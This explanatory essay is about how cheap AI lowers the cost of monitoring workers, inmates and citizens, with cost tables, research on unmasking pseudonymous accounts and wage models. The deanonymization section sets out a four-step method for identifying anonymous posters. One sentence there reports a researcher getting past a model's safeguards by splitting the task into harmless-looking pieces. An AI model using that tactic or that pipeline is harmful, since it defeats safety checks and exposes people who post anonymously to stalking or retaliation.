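# How cheap AI monitoring shifts power between employers, states and individuals

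## What monitoring is and how it gives one party power over another

Monitoring means collecting information about what people do and interpreting it in order to reward, punish or direct them. Employers monitor staff, police forces monitor suspects, and governments monitor both their own officials and the public. Computers made collection cheap long ago, but people still had to read the messages, listen to the calls and judge what they meant. Their wages limited how much monitoring anyone could afford. AI software now does much of that work.

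In the 2010s, the United States federal prison system handled more inmate email than its staff could monitor as required. Between January 2015 and mid-September 2017, inmates sent more than 390 million emails and received more than 420 million, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' Monitoring of Inmate Communications* (2020). The bureau stored each email for 180 days. Under its policy, staff had to read everything that high-risk inmates wrote or received, about 1 percent of the traffic, and sample the rest at random. Several staff members told the auditors that doing both was "just not possible". The auditors watched one employee read inmates' emails while listening to inmates' phone calls. Unless someone put an email on hold, the system released it after an hour, read or unread. Staff wanted to limit how many emails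 inmates could send, or charge them more than the existing five cents a minute.

Prison telephone companies now offer AI monitoring as a different solution. According to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*, Securus Technologies built one AI model from seven years of recorded calls in Texas prisons, then piloted a broader one that can also analyze texts, emails and video calls and passes suspicious passages to human agents. A rival product that LEO Technologies launched in July 2026 identifies who is speaking on a call, though Stan (2026) noted in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* that the company's press release and product page are inconsistent on this point. With such tools, 800 million emails are no longer too many to read, though how well the tools work is a separate matter.

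American brokerage firms have gone through the same change as employers. Regulators require them to supervise what their staff write to clients. For most of two decades, a firm could defend reviewing only 5 to 10 percent of messages as reasonable because nobody could read them all. Hoyle (2026) argues in *Communications Audits* that AI lets the same compliance team cover every message, and that examiners will soon ask why a firm still reviews only a sample. Hoyle works for a company that sells such software, so the forecast about examiners deserves some caution, but the explanation for why firms sampled matches what the prison auditors saw.

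### Collect, interpret, decide, act

Monitoring has four steps: collecting information, interpreting it, deciding whether to respond, and acting. In the prison case, the bureau stores an email, someone works out that it contains a threat, an official judges that the threat warrants a response, and staff block the message or move the inmate. AI cuts the cost of interpreting more than the cost of the other steps.

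The security technologist Bruce Schneier makes a related distinction between surveillance and spying. A detective conducting surveillance reports where a person went and whom they met, while a detective who spies reports what they said. Schneier's *AI and Spying* (2026) predicts an era of mass spying, because software can now follow the content of conversations as cheaply as computers once logged that they took place. Video tools are also becoming able to interpret what they record. Older tools offered police a few dozen preset searches. Newer ones accept a description in ordinary language, such as two men handing over a bag or a car that has passed the same spot several times, according to a Financial Times report discussed in Schneier's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026). A European official quoted there said, "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects".

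Managers can query their archives in the same way. Marc Benioff runs Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack. According to Fast Company's *Your boss's AI may already be reading your Slack messages*, he said on a podcast that he asks Slack's AI "What are my employees upset about?" He also mentioned direct messages, but a company representative later said he had meant only public, companywide channels.

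Automated interpretation is older than AI, but its results used to be disappointing. The prison bureau's email system, for example, could highlight key words, but at one time the national list ran to four pages and flagged so many harmless emails that officials found it useless and cut it down. A word list shifts work from interpreting to deciding, because a person must check every flag. AI saves money to the extent that its flags are worth checking.

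The cost of deciding and acting falls less evenly. Software can rank cases and recommend a response, but an arrest still takes officers and a cell, and a dismissal may end in a legal dispute. When the response is a database change, such as withholding a bonus or blocking an account, software can carry out all four steps for almost nothing.

Cheap AI monitoring can also be applied to old calls, recorded when no agency could have listened to them all. Manríquez (2026) reported in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wants to build voice profiles from millions of calls already in its archives. The profiles would cover both detainees and the people outside who answered their calls. In November 2026 the agency was still only asking vendors for information and had not specified how long it would keep the profiles.

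### Principals, agents and what each can lose

Monitoring matters most where one party depends on another whose conduct it cannot easily see. Economists call the party that wants something done the principal. The agent is the party that does it and knows more about how it was done. In the 1980s, operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear power plant, who were agents of its owners, were sleeping in the control room. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) reports that the plant faced a closure of more than 20 months, during which replacement power was costing the owners about $14 million a month. An agent's small gain, in this case some sleep, can cause the principal a very large loss, and the principal may learn of it late.

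A principal who finds out what an agent has done also needs a way to make it matter to the agent. Power here means one party's ability to get another to act as it wishes because it can impose a loss on them. The size of that loss depends on the agent's outside option, which is what the agent would have after leaving the relationship, such as another job or unemployment benefit. Suppose a job is worth 1,000 to a worker and her outside option is worth 800. The difference of 200 is her rent, the amount she receives above the minimum that would keep her in the job, and she loses it if she is dismissed. If a rival firm offers her a job worth 1,000, she loses nothing by being dismissed, so her employer's threat to fire her has no effect, however closely he watches her.

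Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argue that this kind of power exists even in a competitive market, where either side can walk away, though some economists doubt it. Their *Economy* defines power as the ability of one agent to control the behavior of others, and finds it even in voluntary exchange. Palermo (2016) summarizes their reasoning: when a market does not clear, the side with fewer members can easily find new partners, so only that side can credibly threaten to leave. An employer with a queue of applicants therefore has power over the person in the job. Bowles and Gintis (2007), in *Power*, add that when contracts leave things unspecified, the stronger party may use its power to benefit everyone or to gain at the weaker party's expense. For example, a threat that kept the sleeping operators awake would have benefited the plant and its neighbors.

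A person's agreement is therefore weak evidence that no one has power over them. Basu (1986) goes further, modeling a farm laborer who accepts a deal with a landlord that leaves the laborer with negative utility. Basu argues that such an exchange can look voluntary and still be indirectly coercive.

### When a threat deters

The ability to impose a loss does little if the principal never learns when to impose it. Detection probability is the chance that someone notices an unwanted act and traces it to the person who did it. For a person who weighs gains and losses at face value, a threat deters the act when

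detection probability × penalty ≥ gain from the act.

If an act brings the agent 100 and the penalty is 1,000, a detection probability of 10 percent is enough to deter it, because 0.10 × 1,000 = 100. If the penalty is capped at 200, as when an employer can do no worse than dismiss a worker, the principal needs to detect half of all such acts. At a cap of 100 the principal must detect every one, and below 100 no amount of monitoring deters the agent. These probabilities apply if the agent keeps the gain after being caught. If the principal can take it back, they fall to about 9 percent for the penalty of 1,000 and 33 percent for the penalty of 200.

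Monitoring deters an agent to the extent that the agent expects to be detected. Federal inmates, for example, had to acknowledge at every login that the Bureau of Prisons would monitor their emails, and an inmate who believed the notice would have greatly overestimated the chance of detection.

People also differ in how they treat risk. A 10 percent chance of losing 1,000 and a 50 percent chance of losing 200 cost the same on average, but a cautious person fears the first more, while a gambler fears the second. Judges have long held that certainty of punishment deters better than severity. The economist Gary Becker, who built the modern theory of enforcement on such calculations, concluded that if the judges are right, offenders must be gamblers, at least over the range of punishments they face.

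### Rare harsh penalties and frequent small ones

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) asked which mix of detection and punishment costs society least. Detection costs money, mostly for wages, which made up 85 to 90 percent of police costs according to an official estimate he cites. Raising a fine costs almost nothing. If a government halves the chance of conviction and doubles the punishment, a risk-neutral offender faces the same expected penalty, and the government needs fewer police. By this logic, the government should repeat the step until the chance of detection is close to zero and the penalty is enormous. Becker thought this pressure on budgets was a promising explanation of why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them so severely.

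A hypothetical example shows how cheaper detection can remove an employer's need for harsh penalties. An employer wants to deter 1,000 workers from an act worth 100 to each of them, and an inspection that always reveals the truth costs 20. Inspecting 10 percent of workers costs 2,000 and requires a penalty of 1,000, while inspecting half costs 10,000 and requires a penalty of 200. The employer would much prefer the first option. If the price of an inspection falls to 0.10, inspecting everyone costs only 100, and a penalty of 100 is enough to deter them.

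Becker's conclusion about technology is similar but more guarded. Better police methods, among which he listed "computer control", lower the best level of punishment. They don't necessarily raise the best level of detection, because they also make each remaining offense cheaper to deal with, which weakens the case for preventing it. Becker suggested that this might explain why punishments had grown milder as policing improved. He assumed that the goal was to minimize losses to society as a whole, including the suffering of the punished. That assumption matters a good deal when others borrow the argument, because an employer or a dictator may not count that suffering.

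Employers monitor their workers closely instead of relying on rare, harsh penalties, even though no constitution requires them to make the punishment fit the crime. In a model by Dickens and colleagues, workers post a bond that they forfeit if the firm catches them shirking. If the bond can be any size, the firm should spend nothing on monitoring and ask for a bond large enough to deter shirking. In practice, about 7 percent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and companies checked every expense claim when they could have spot-checked a few and punished cheats severely.

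Dickens and colleagues considered several explanations for this. Workers may fear losing a large bond because of a mistaken accusation, or a dishonest one made by a firm that wants to keep the bond. They gave more weight to law and morale. American and English courts refuse to enforce contract terms that punish a breach beyond the damage it did, and workers who think a punishment is unjust tend to work less well, even if they never shirked. Both limit the penalty, as in the worked example where the principal needs 50 percent detection. A firm with limited penalties must monitor more closely or pay workers enough above what they could earn elsewhere to deter them from risking dismissal.

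This makes cheap monitoring more valuable to employers than Becker's theory alone would imply. Employers could not deter misconduct with severe penalties, so they had to rely on supervisors' time, and much conduct was not worth that time. By one estimate, companies in the 1980s could have saved up to $3 billion a year by reclaiming the airline miles that employees earned on business trips. One oil company had three clerks working only on this, but most large firms gave up because the effort cost more than the miles were worth. Software that can read every itinerary removes that reason for giving up, as it does for monitoring short breaks or sharp remarks to customers. Small penalties suit small offenses, and they rarely provoke the resistance that severe ones do. Becker noted, for example, that juries may decline to convict when the punishment is very severe.

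Workers do not necessarily prefer the new arrangement, even though more accurate monitoring should at least protect the innocent from false blame. Dickens and colleagues observed that workers were already objecting to computer monitoring strongly enough that members of Congress were seeking to limit it.

### Three relationships

Economists have studied the relationship between employer and worker in the most detail. The worker can quit, so she stands to lose roughly her rent, meaning the amount by which the job is better for her than her next best option. A good outside option therefore protects her even when she is closely monitored.

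Few citizens can easily leave their state, and the state can do more than withdraw a benefit. It can imprison people, leaving them far worse off than if they had never dealt with it. Where courts and elections work, they limit the penalties the state can impose. Elsewhere, the main limit may be how much the state can find out, and AI loosens that limit.

The third pair is rulers and the people who carry out their orders. Basu describes rulers in a classical dictatorship as using rewards and retribution to dominate a majority and sustain the regime. They rely on agents such as police officers, soldiers and clerks to hand out the retribution. These agents can look away, take bribes or refuse, and a ruler who depends on them must worry about what they could do to him. The American prison auditors met a mild version of this problem. They could not establish whether staff had read the translated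 emails of high-risk inmates, because the system did not record how long anyone spent on a message. Software can take over some of the agents' work, and a ruler can also use it to watch the agents who remain.

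## How far the cost of reading, watching and identifying people has fallen

Police once had to pay people to follow a suspect. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated what it cost US federal agents to track one person's movements in secret. An FBI agent cost about $50 an hour. A team of five cars, enough to cover every way a suspect might turn, cost $275 an hour including fuel. Hiding a GPS device on the suspect's car instead took four hours of agents' time plus a $40 monthly fee, which came to $0.36 an hour over 28 days. The phone company Sprint charged police $30 a month to report where a phone was, or about $0.04 an hour.

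New equipment saved a lot of money only when it replaced people. The radio beepers of the 1980s let agents follow a car from a few miles away, but two agents still had to drive behind it the whole time, at about $105 an hour. With GPS nobody had to follow the car, and the cost of four weeks' tracking fell from $184,800 to $240. The saving was much smaller for a single day, because GPS cost $10 an hour when used for only that long.

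Bankston and Soltani's figures cover only the cost of finding out where someone went, not the cost of reviewing the data or using it in an investigation. Leaving out those costs may not matter much for one suspect's movements, but it matters a great deal for phone calls, because someone has to listen for as long as the callers talked.

In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, Schneier (2023) distinguished surveillance from spying and pointed out that stored records already let police search the past, for example for every red sedan that drove down a road last month. Once software can search conversations in the same way, an agency can find out who has discussed a topic in the past month and how the discussion changed. It can also map an organization by looking for someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then for the recipients. Schneier conceded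 that the tools missed important things and got others wrong, as human listeners also do.

### The price of reading everything one person says

Suppose a person speaks and writes 16,000 words a day. A human who reads 250 words a minute would need 64 minutes to read a transcript of one day. At $30 an hour, that costs $32 a day, or about $11,700 a year.

AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and 16,000 words come to about 21,000 tokens. Tokens the model writes (output) cost more than tokens it reads (input). In October 2025, Anthropic's cheapest new model cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, according to Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks these prices (Willison, 2025, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*). By November 2026, he was listing small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta at a tenth of those prices (Willison, 2026). The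 table applies these prices to the 16,000 words and assumes that the model also writes a 300-word summary each day.

| Reader | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Human at $30 an hour | n/a | $11,680 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | $1 / $5 | $8.40 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Muse Ember, November 2026 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.84 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | $2 / $10 | $17 |
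| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | $8 / $40 | $67 |

Reading alone costs $0.77 a year with a small model. The totals leave out transcribing speech, and they would rise if the model reasoned at length before answering, since companies also charge for reasoning tokens. An extra 5,000 output tokens a day would bring the small model to about $1.75 a year and the flagship to about $140. Both would still cost far less than the human, who doesn't write a summary in this example.

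The cheap models are also weaker. Muse Ember scored about 36 at its highest setting on a general index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while OpenAI's flagship at the time scored 53. A buyer can partly make up for this by having the small model read everything and send only the passages that look important to a flagship model. If it sends 1 percent, the yearly cost per person is about $1.50.

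Using AI to read the words of all 340 million Americans would cost about $290 million a year, or $0.84 per person. Using human readers would cost about $4 trillion.

The same arithmetic applies to existing stores of text. If the roughly 800 million emails in the federal prison audit averaged 200 words, paying people to read them would have cost $320 million, while a small model could read them for about $21,000. American banks send the Treasury several million suspicious activity reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up. If each report were 1,000 words long, a small model could read four million of them for about $525.

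### How fast model prices fall

OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 and $1 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna at its launch in July 2026. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares the two and calculates that prices roughly halved each year. By the end of July, OpenAI had cut Luna's price to $0.20. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (2026), OpenAI was then selling the same ability as its March flagship for about a thirteenth of the price. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, studied prices across the market and found a 600-fold fall since 2020, with prices halving every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

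Costs have not fallen steadily. The price of Anthropic's small models rose from $0.25 per million input tokens to $0.80 and then to $1 before falling to $0.10. Google scheduled the price of its main Gemini 4 models to double on December 1, 2026. Contract prices for memory chips also rose 80 to 90 percent in a single quarter going into 2026, according to figures collected in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026).

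The price of a fixed level of AI ability falls much faster. Using data up to early 2025, the research group Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of matching older models' test scores fell. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the tests and scores, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

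A later essay, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), estimated a slower decline of "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year. It warned that the earlier data did not account for models that reason at length, and that developers may have tuned cheap models to do well on the tests. On one hard mathematics test, the cost of reaching a score of about 27 percent fell threefold in eight months, which is about fivefold a year. The rate depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates for two other mathematics tests, in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one and 3.2-fold on the other.

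### Watching 100 million cameras

In 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimated that AI could look at one frame every ten seconds from each of the 100 million security cameras in the United States for $30 billion a year, or $300 a camera. Paying guards $30 an hour to watch one camera around the clock would cost about $263,000 a year. If each guard watched twenty screens at once, the cost would still be about $13,000 per camera.

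Patel's figure is consistent with late-2026 prices. Each camera would produce about 3.2 million frames a year, so $300 works out to about a hundredth of a cent per frame. At $0.10 per million tokens, that buys roughly 950 tokens, which is plausible for one image, although the number of tokens per image varies a good deal between models.

He also assumed the cost would fall tenfold each year, reaching $300 million after two years. That is at the top of Epoch AI's later range. The table shows how much the assumption matters.

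| Yearly fall in cost | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | $30 billion | $3 billion | $300 million | $30 million | $3 million |
| Fivefold | $30 billion | $6 billion | $1.2 billion | $240 million | $48 million |
| Twofold | $30 billion | $15 billion | $7.5 billion | $3.8 billion | $1.9 billion |

The twofold row may be closer to the truth than it looks. Epoch AI's rates measure how quickly cheap models gain abilities that once required expensive ones. Patel's estimate already assumes roughly the cheapest price on the market, and that price has barely moved. A small Google model in Epoch AI's data cost $0.07 per million tokens in October 2024, two years before Willison's list of models at $0.10. Buyers got much better models over that time, but for about the same money. If today's small models can already interpret a frame well enough, the bill will fall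 tenfold only if companies sell tokens for a cent per million or models need far fewer tokens per image. An agency could also run its own small model or skip frames in which nothing has changed. If the task needs a flagship model, a tenfold yearly fall is more believable, but the starting cost is far above $30 billion.

Patel's scheme would use about 25 quadrillion tokens a month. In May 2026 Google's chief executive put the company's entire monthly volume at 3.2 quadrillion, seven times the figure of a year earlier. Goldman Sachs expected AI use to reach 120 quadrillion a month by 2030, according to *Memory Scarcity*, and watching American cameras would take about a fifth of that. A buyer who needed that much capacity could not count on paying today's list price.

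Analysing one frame every ten seconds would also miss a lot. Schneier described intelligence officers running searches on video, including one for two men handing over a bag. If the handover takes two seconds, four out of five will fall between frames. Analysing one frame every second would catch them, but would cost ten times as much.

These uncertainties matter less to anyone with fewer cameras. A town with 500 cameras would pay $150,000 a year at Patel's rate, and could pay much less by searching the footage only after a crime.

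### Putting names to anonymous accounts

People who post under a pseudonym often reveal details such as their profession, their city or where they studied. A patient investigator could often identify them from these details, but seldom had a reason to spend the hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do this work instead.

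Researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose identities they could check because the users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and an AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly, or 67 percent, and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess at the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6. At Bankston and Soltani's rate for an FBI agent, $6 pays for about seven minutes of an agent's time.

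The researchers also built a cheaper method for searching large groups. It works in four steps:

1. A model summarizes what each account reveals about its owner.
2. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers, so that it can quickly find the most similar accounts.
3. A cheap model picks the best match from the 100 most similar accounts, and a stronger model checks it.
4. The stronger model gives its confidence, and the researchers discard guesses below a threshold.

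Researchers tested the method on 987 LinkedIn profiles, looking for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. It found 45 percent of the accounts when the threshold was set so that 99 percent of its guesses were right. An older statistical technique, which compared details such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1 percent.

A larger pool of candidates protects people less than one might expect. At 90 percent accuracy, the method found 68 percent of accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000. Extending the trend to 100 million candidates gives about 27 percent, though that is far beyond the range of the data.

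Posting less offers more protection. In another test, Lermen and colleagues took Reddit users who discussed films, split each user's activity into two profiles, and tried to match the profiles using only the films mentioned. At 90 percent accuracy, they matched 3 percent of users whose profiles had one film in common and 48 percent of those with ten or more.

People who link their account to their LinkedIn profile are making little effort to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates would probably be lower for people who are trying to. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to change less, since a well-calibrated system should decline to guess when it has little evidence. Their one test on people whose identities were actually hidden was small. The agent tried to identify 33 of the 125 scientists whose interviews about their use of AI Anthropic had published in partly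 redacted form. It offered 11 names, and the researchers judged 9 to be right, although they could not confirm this. A researcher named Li had earlier identified 6 out of 24, but only by breaking the work into harmless-looking tasks to get past the model's safeguards, which Lermen and colleagues did not need to do.

The experiments are good evidence that identifying people has become cheap, but weaker evidence of how many careful people the models would identify. The models relied on the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, but a government, employer or stalker can now afford to look for those clues in thousands of accounts.

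### What has not become cheap

All of these calculations assume that someone already has the words or the pictures, but most conversations still go unrecorded, and cameras cost money. Flock Safety charged its first customers $2,000 to $3,000 a year for each license-plate camera, according to *Flock and the Future of Safety in American Cities* by a16z, an investor in the company. That is seven to ten times what it would cost to interpret a camera's pictures under Patel's scheme. Cheap interpretation therefore makes the biggest difference where cameras are already installed, as in China, which has more than 600 million.

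The data may also belong to someone else, who can refuse to share it or charge for it. In Bankston and Soltani's figures, Sprint charged the police $30 to track a phone for 28 days, while T-Mobile charged $2,800 for much the same service. Websites can make mass identification harder by limiting how many posts an outsider can download.

People still have to do the investigating, and cheap automated reading can give them more work. Suppose software reads the words of 340 million Americans and flags one person in a thousand each day, or 340,000 people. Having a person check each flag for 15 minutes at $30 an hour would cost about $930 million a year, more than three times as much as the reading. Similarly, the Treasury could have software read and rank four million of its suspicious activity reports for $525, but agents would still have to obtain bank records and interview people before they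 could charge anyone.

Arrests and trials remain expensive too, but fines may become cheaper to issue. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) describes a possible system that would recognize people by their faces and fine them on the spot for breaking almost any rule, much as speed cameras do for speeding. The authorities would then need officers and courts only for people who contested the fine or refused to pay.

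## How better detection changes wages and effort

An employer whose software reads everything a worker writes, for about a dollar a year, will usually notice idleness sooner. When effort is hard to see, employers often pay a worker more than the minimum that would keep her in the job, so that she has something to lose. Economists call this an efficiency wage, a wage above the level at which everyone who wanted a job could find one. Their theory, which long predates such software, implies that better detection removes much of the reason to pay it.

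### The wage that stops shirking

Shapiro and Stiglitz set out the standard model in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984). Workers either work or shirk, and shirkers produce nothing. The firm cannot tell from its total output who is shirking, so it relies on monitoring, and the worst it can do to a shirker is fire her. The model uses seven quantities, with money here in thousands of dollars a year:

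- w is the wage.
- z is a person's income while unemployed.
- e is the cost of effort, or what a worker would give up to avoid a year of working properly.
- r is the interest rate at which workers discount the future.
- b is the rate at which jobs end for reasons other than shirking.
- u is the unemployment rate.
- q is the rate at which the firm catches shirkers, so q = 12 means about once a month.

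The wage follows in four steps.

1. Shirking saves the worker effort at a rate of e a year and exposes her to dismissal at a rate of q. Dismissal costs her the rent, counted here over her whole future. She works if q × rent ≥ e, so the rent must be at least e/q.
2. A job leaves her better off than unemployment by w − e − z a year. She loses that advantage if the job ends, at rate b. It also stops counting once she would have found another job anyway, at a rate that can be called a. Discounted at r, the rent is therefore (w − e − z) / (r + a + b).
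3. Setting this equal to e/q gives w = z + e + (r + a + b)(e/q).
4. When unemployment is steady, as many people leave jobs as find them, so b(1 − u) = au. Rearranging gives a + b = b/u.

To prevent shirking, the firm must therefore pay

w ≥ z + e + (r + b/u)(e/q).

The first two terms compensate workers for the unemployment income they give up and for their effort. The rest is a premium that makes the job worth keeping. As unemployment approaches zero, the premium grows without limit because dismissal stops being a threat.

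Suppose z = 10 and e = 5, both in thousands of dollars, r = 0.05, b = 0.2 and u = 0.05. If the firm catches shirkers about once a year, it must pay $35,250, of which $20,250 is the premium. The rent is only $5,000, because a dismissed worker would find another job after about 14 weeks. The wage falls to $16,690 if the firm catches shirkers monthly and to $15,390 if it catches them weekly. Most of the saving comes from the move to monthly detection, and going from monthly to weekly saves only another $1,300 per worker.

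### When unemployment adjusts

Firms that could hire at 16.69 would want many more workers than at 35.25, so unemployment would fall below 5 percent. Dismissed workers would then find new jobs sooner, and firms would have to raise wages to keep the threat of dismissal effective. The table includes a further assumption that the wage firms are willing to pay falls by 0.75 for each extra 1 percent of the labor force they employ.

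| Firm catches a shirker | Rent | Wage if unemployment stays at 5% | Wage after unemployment adjusts | Unemployment after adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About once a year | 5.00 | 35.25 | 35.25 | 5.0% |
| About once a month | 0.42 | 16.69 | 31.87 | 0.5% |
| About once a week | 0.10 | 15.39 | 31.59 | 0.1% |

With monthly detection, about 4.5 more of every 100 people in the labor force have a job, and the 95 who already had one take a pay cut of about 10 percent. For every 100 people in the labor force, output rises by roughly $151,000 a year, while total pay falls by about $177,000. The owners gain the sum of the two, about $330,000, minus the cost of monitoring.

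How far wages fall depends on how many more people firms want to hire. If firms would hire any number of workers at 35.25, the wage would not fall, and unemployment would drop to 0.4 percent. If they never hired anyone extra, the wage would fall to 16.69. The rent shrinks to 0.42 in every case, because it depends only on e and q. Workers can lose their rent without a pay cut, because a job becomes so easy to replace that having one is no longer much of an advantage.

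An unemployment rate of 0.5 percent is not a realistic forecast, because the model leaves out the time workers take to find jobs that suit them. Shapiro and Stiglitz thought that the need for discipline explained only part of unemployment, and mattered most in lower-paid, blue-collar work.

### Why firms don't ask for a deposit

Dickens and colleagues found several obstacles to large bonds, which are deposits that workers forfeit if they shirk. Not all of these obstacles apply to dismissal. American courts have traditionally let a firm fire a shirker, even when the worker loses much more in seniority pay than the shirking cost the firm. A well-paid job therefore works like a bond that the courts allow.

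Critics of efficiency wages asked why firms do not recover the rent by charging workers upfront for these jobs. Dickens and colleagues replied that people also queue for jobs covered by minimum wage laws, and employers there do not seem to recover all the rent. A firm that sold its jobs would find it harder to recruit, and workers who felt the charge was unfair might work less hard.

Since firms can neither take large deposits nor sell jobs, cheaper monitoring gives them a reason to rely less on high wages.

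### Do firms monitor too much?

Acemoglu and Newman (2002), in *The labor market and corporate structure*, argue that firms spend more on monitoring than is good for the economy. In the simplest version of their model, a worker caught shirking gets no pay, so the wage must be at least e, the amount that would just compensate the worker for the effort, divided by the chance of being caught. If e is 5 and the chance is 25 percent, the firm must pay at least 20. If the firm raises the chance to 50 percent, it only has to pay 10.

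Suppose extra monitoring costs a firm 6 per worker and lets it cut each worker's wage by 10. The firm gains 4 per worker, while each worker loses 10 and does the same work as before. Together, the firm and the worker are worse off by 6, the cost of the monitoring. Acemoglu and Newman call this a type of rent-seeking, meaning spending that captures income without creating any.

Laws or unions that push up wages can therefore reduce monitoring. A well-paid worker already has a lot to lose if fired, so the firm can spend less on supervisors. Pushing up wages this way reduces employment, but it may still raise output, net of the cost of effort and monitoring, or reduce it only slightly. The model could also help explain why the United States and Canada employed more managers per worker than Italy, Spain, Japan and Norway, although countries define "manager" differently. In the model, however,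 no policy can help workers without hurting owners.

Shapiro and Stiglitz's model has too much monitoring and too much employment in the special case where each extra worker adds the same amount to output. Each firm monitors because it cannot affect the unemployment rate on its own. If all firms hired slightly fewer people, workers would be more afraid of unemployment, and firms could monitor them less. Shapiro and Stiglitz suggested taxing monitoring and returning the proceeds to firms.

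*Harms of AI* (Acemoglu 2023) extends the worry about monitoring to AI. But the argument about waste weakens as monitoring gets cheaper. If the extra monitoring in the example costs 0.01 instead of 6, almost nothing is wasted, but the worker still loses 10. A case for limiting AI monitoring then has to rest on who gets the income, or on harms the model leaves out, such as stress, lost privacy and false accusations. High wages also gave workers some protection, because a firm that paid well had little need for more supervisors. Cheap software weakens that protection, since even those firms have little reason to turn down monitoring that is nearly free.

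### When effort can change

So far the worker's effort has been fixed, but in practice a firm that detects idleness more easily may also demand a faster pace. In the earlier example with unemployment at 5 percent, suppose a firm that catches shirkers monthly starts asking for effort that costs the worker 8 instead of 5. The wage it must pay rises from 16.69 to 20.70, but most of the increase compensates the worker for harder work, and the rent is still only 0.67.

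In *Estimating the Shirking Model with Variable Effort*, Strobl and Walsh show that better monitoring can raise wages, lower them or leave them unchanged, depending on how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant. Their model still predicts higher pay for a given amount of effort where monitoring is poor. They tested this prediction on Ghanaian manufacturing workers surveyed in 1998, measuring monitoring by the share of managers and supervisors in each firm and effort by asking workers how tired they were at the end of the day. Extra effort did earn more in poorly monitored workplaces. However, tiredness is a rough measure of effort, since heat or a long walk home can also tire people.

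Earlier studies found both positive and negative effects of supervision on wages, most of them small. Acemoglu (2024), in *Labor Economics, 14.661. Lecture 6*, reviews some of the more direct evidence. Krueger found that fast-food restaurants run by the parent company, where supervision was probably weaker, paid more than those run by franchisees. Cappelli and Chauvin studied a car manufacturer that paid the same wage at all its plants. Where that wage was high compared with other local jobs, the company dismissed fewer workers for misconduct.

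Both results fit the theory without proving it. A plant that pays well by local standards can also choose from better applicants. A later section covers direct experiments with monitoring, which avoid some of these problems.

### The share of income that goes to workers

If monitoring moves income from workers to owners across an economy, wages should shrink as a share of national income. That share has fallen in most rich countries in recent decades, and several economists have suggested that monitoring is part of the reason.

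*A model of power-biased technological change* (Skott and Guy, 2007) argues that new technology let firms watch low-skilled workers more closely, which reduced their power. In the model, this can increase wage inequality, make low-skilled workers work harder and raise their unemployment. Shapiro and Stiglitz's model predicts lower unemployment, but it holds effort fixed. If each worker does more, a firm whose sales are not growing needs fewer people. *Earnings Inequality, Power Bias, and Mismatch* (Skott, 2023) adds that the same technology made top managers harder to monitor, because firms' results became more volatile, which made performance harder for owners to judge. Executive pay then rose very quickly.

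In *Declining labor shares and bargaining power*, Bental and Demougin (2010) start from a conflict between two incentives. Workers who get little of what they produce may not work hard, while owners who expect to give up much of it may not invest in equipment they cannot easily resell. The best division of bargaining power balances the two problems. Better monitoring reduces the problem of workers' effort, so bargaining power can shift toward owners and labor's share can fall.

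Models of this kind imply that productivity should grow faster, as Askenazy (2020) points out in *Worker Surveillance Capital, Labour Share and Productivity*, but in most rich countries its growth had slowed. Askenazy's own model explains the slowdown by assuming that a firm has a fixed amount of capital, which it divides between productive equipment and surveillance. While surveillance technology is poor, the firm buys none, and wages and output grow at the same rate. Once the technology passes a threshold, the firm starts to move capital from production to surveillance, which gets effort from workers more cheaply than good pay does.

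In a simulation, labor's share falls from 60 to 54 percent in ten years, and annual productivity growth falls by about half, from 2.5 to about 1.3 percent. These changes are close to the American figures. Labor's share in US nonfarm business averaged 61.7 percent from 1992 to 2002 and 56.5 percent from 2010 to 2019. The simulated economy can also recover, after 22 years in one version. Workers eventually refuse jobs that combine heavy strain with poor rewards, and as surveillance improves, firms need less capital for it and can move the rest back into production.

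The model's close match with those two trends is weak evidence, because Askenazy built it to reproduce them and chose its parameters. The mechanism also fits cheap AI poorly. In the model, surveillance slows production by using up capital that could have bought machines, but a subscription costing a few dollars per worker uses up very little. If AI monitoring reduces labor's share, productivity seems more likely to rise, as the older prediction held.

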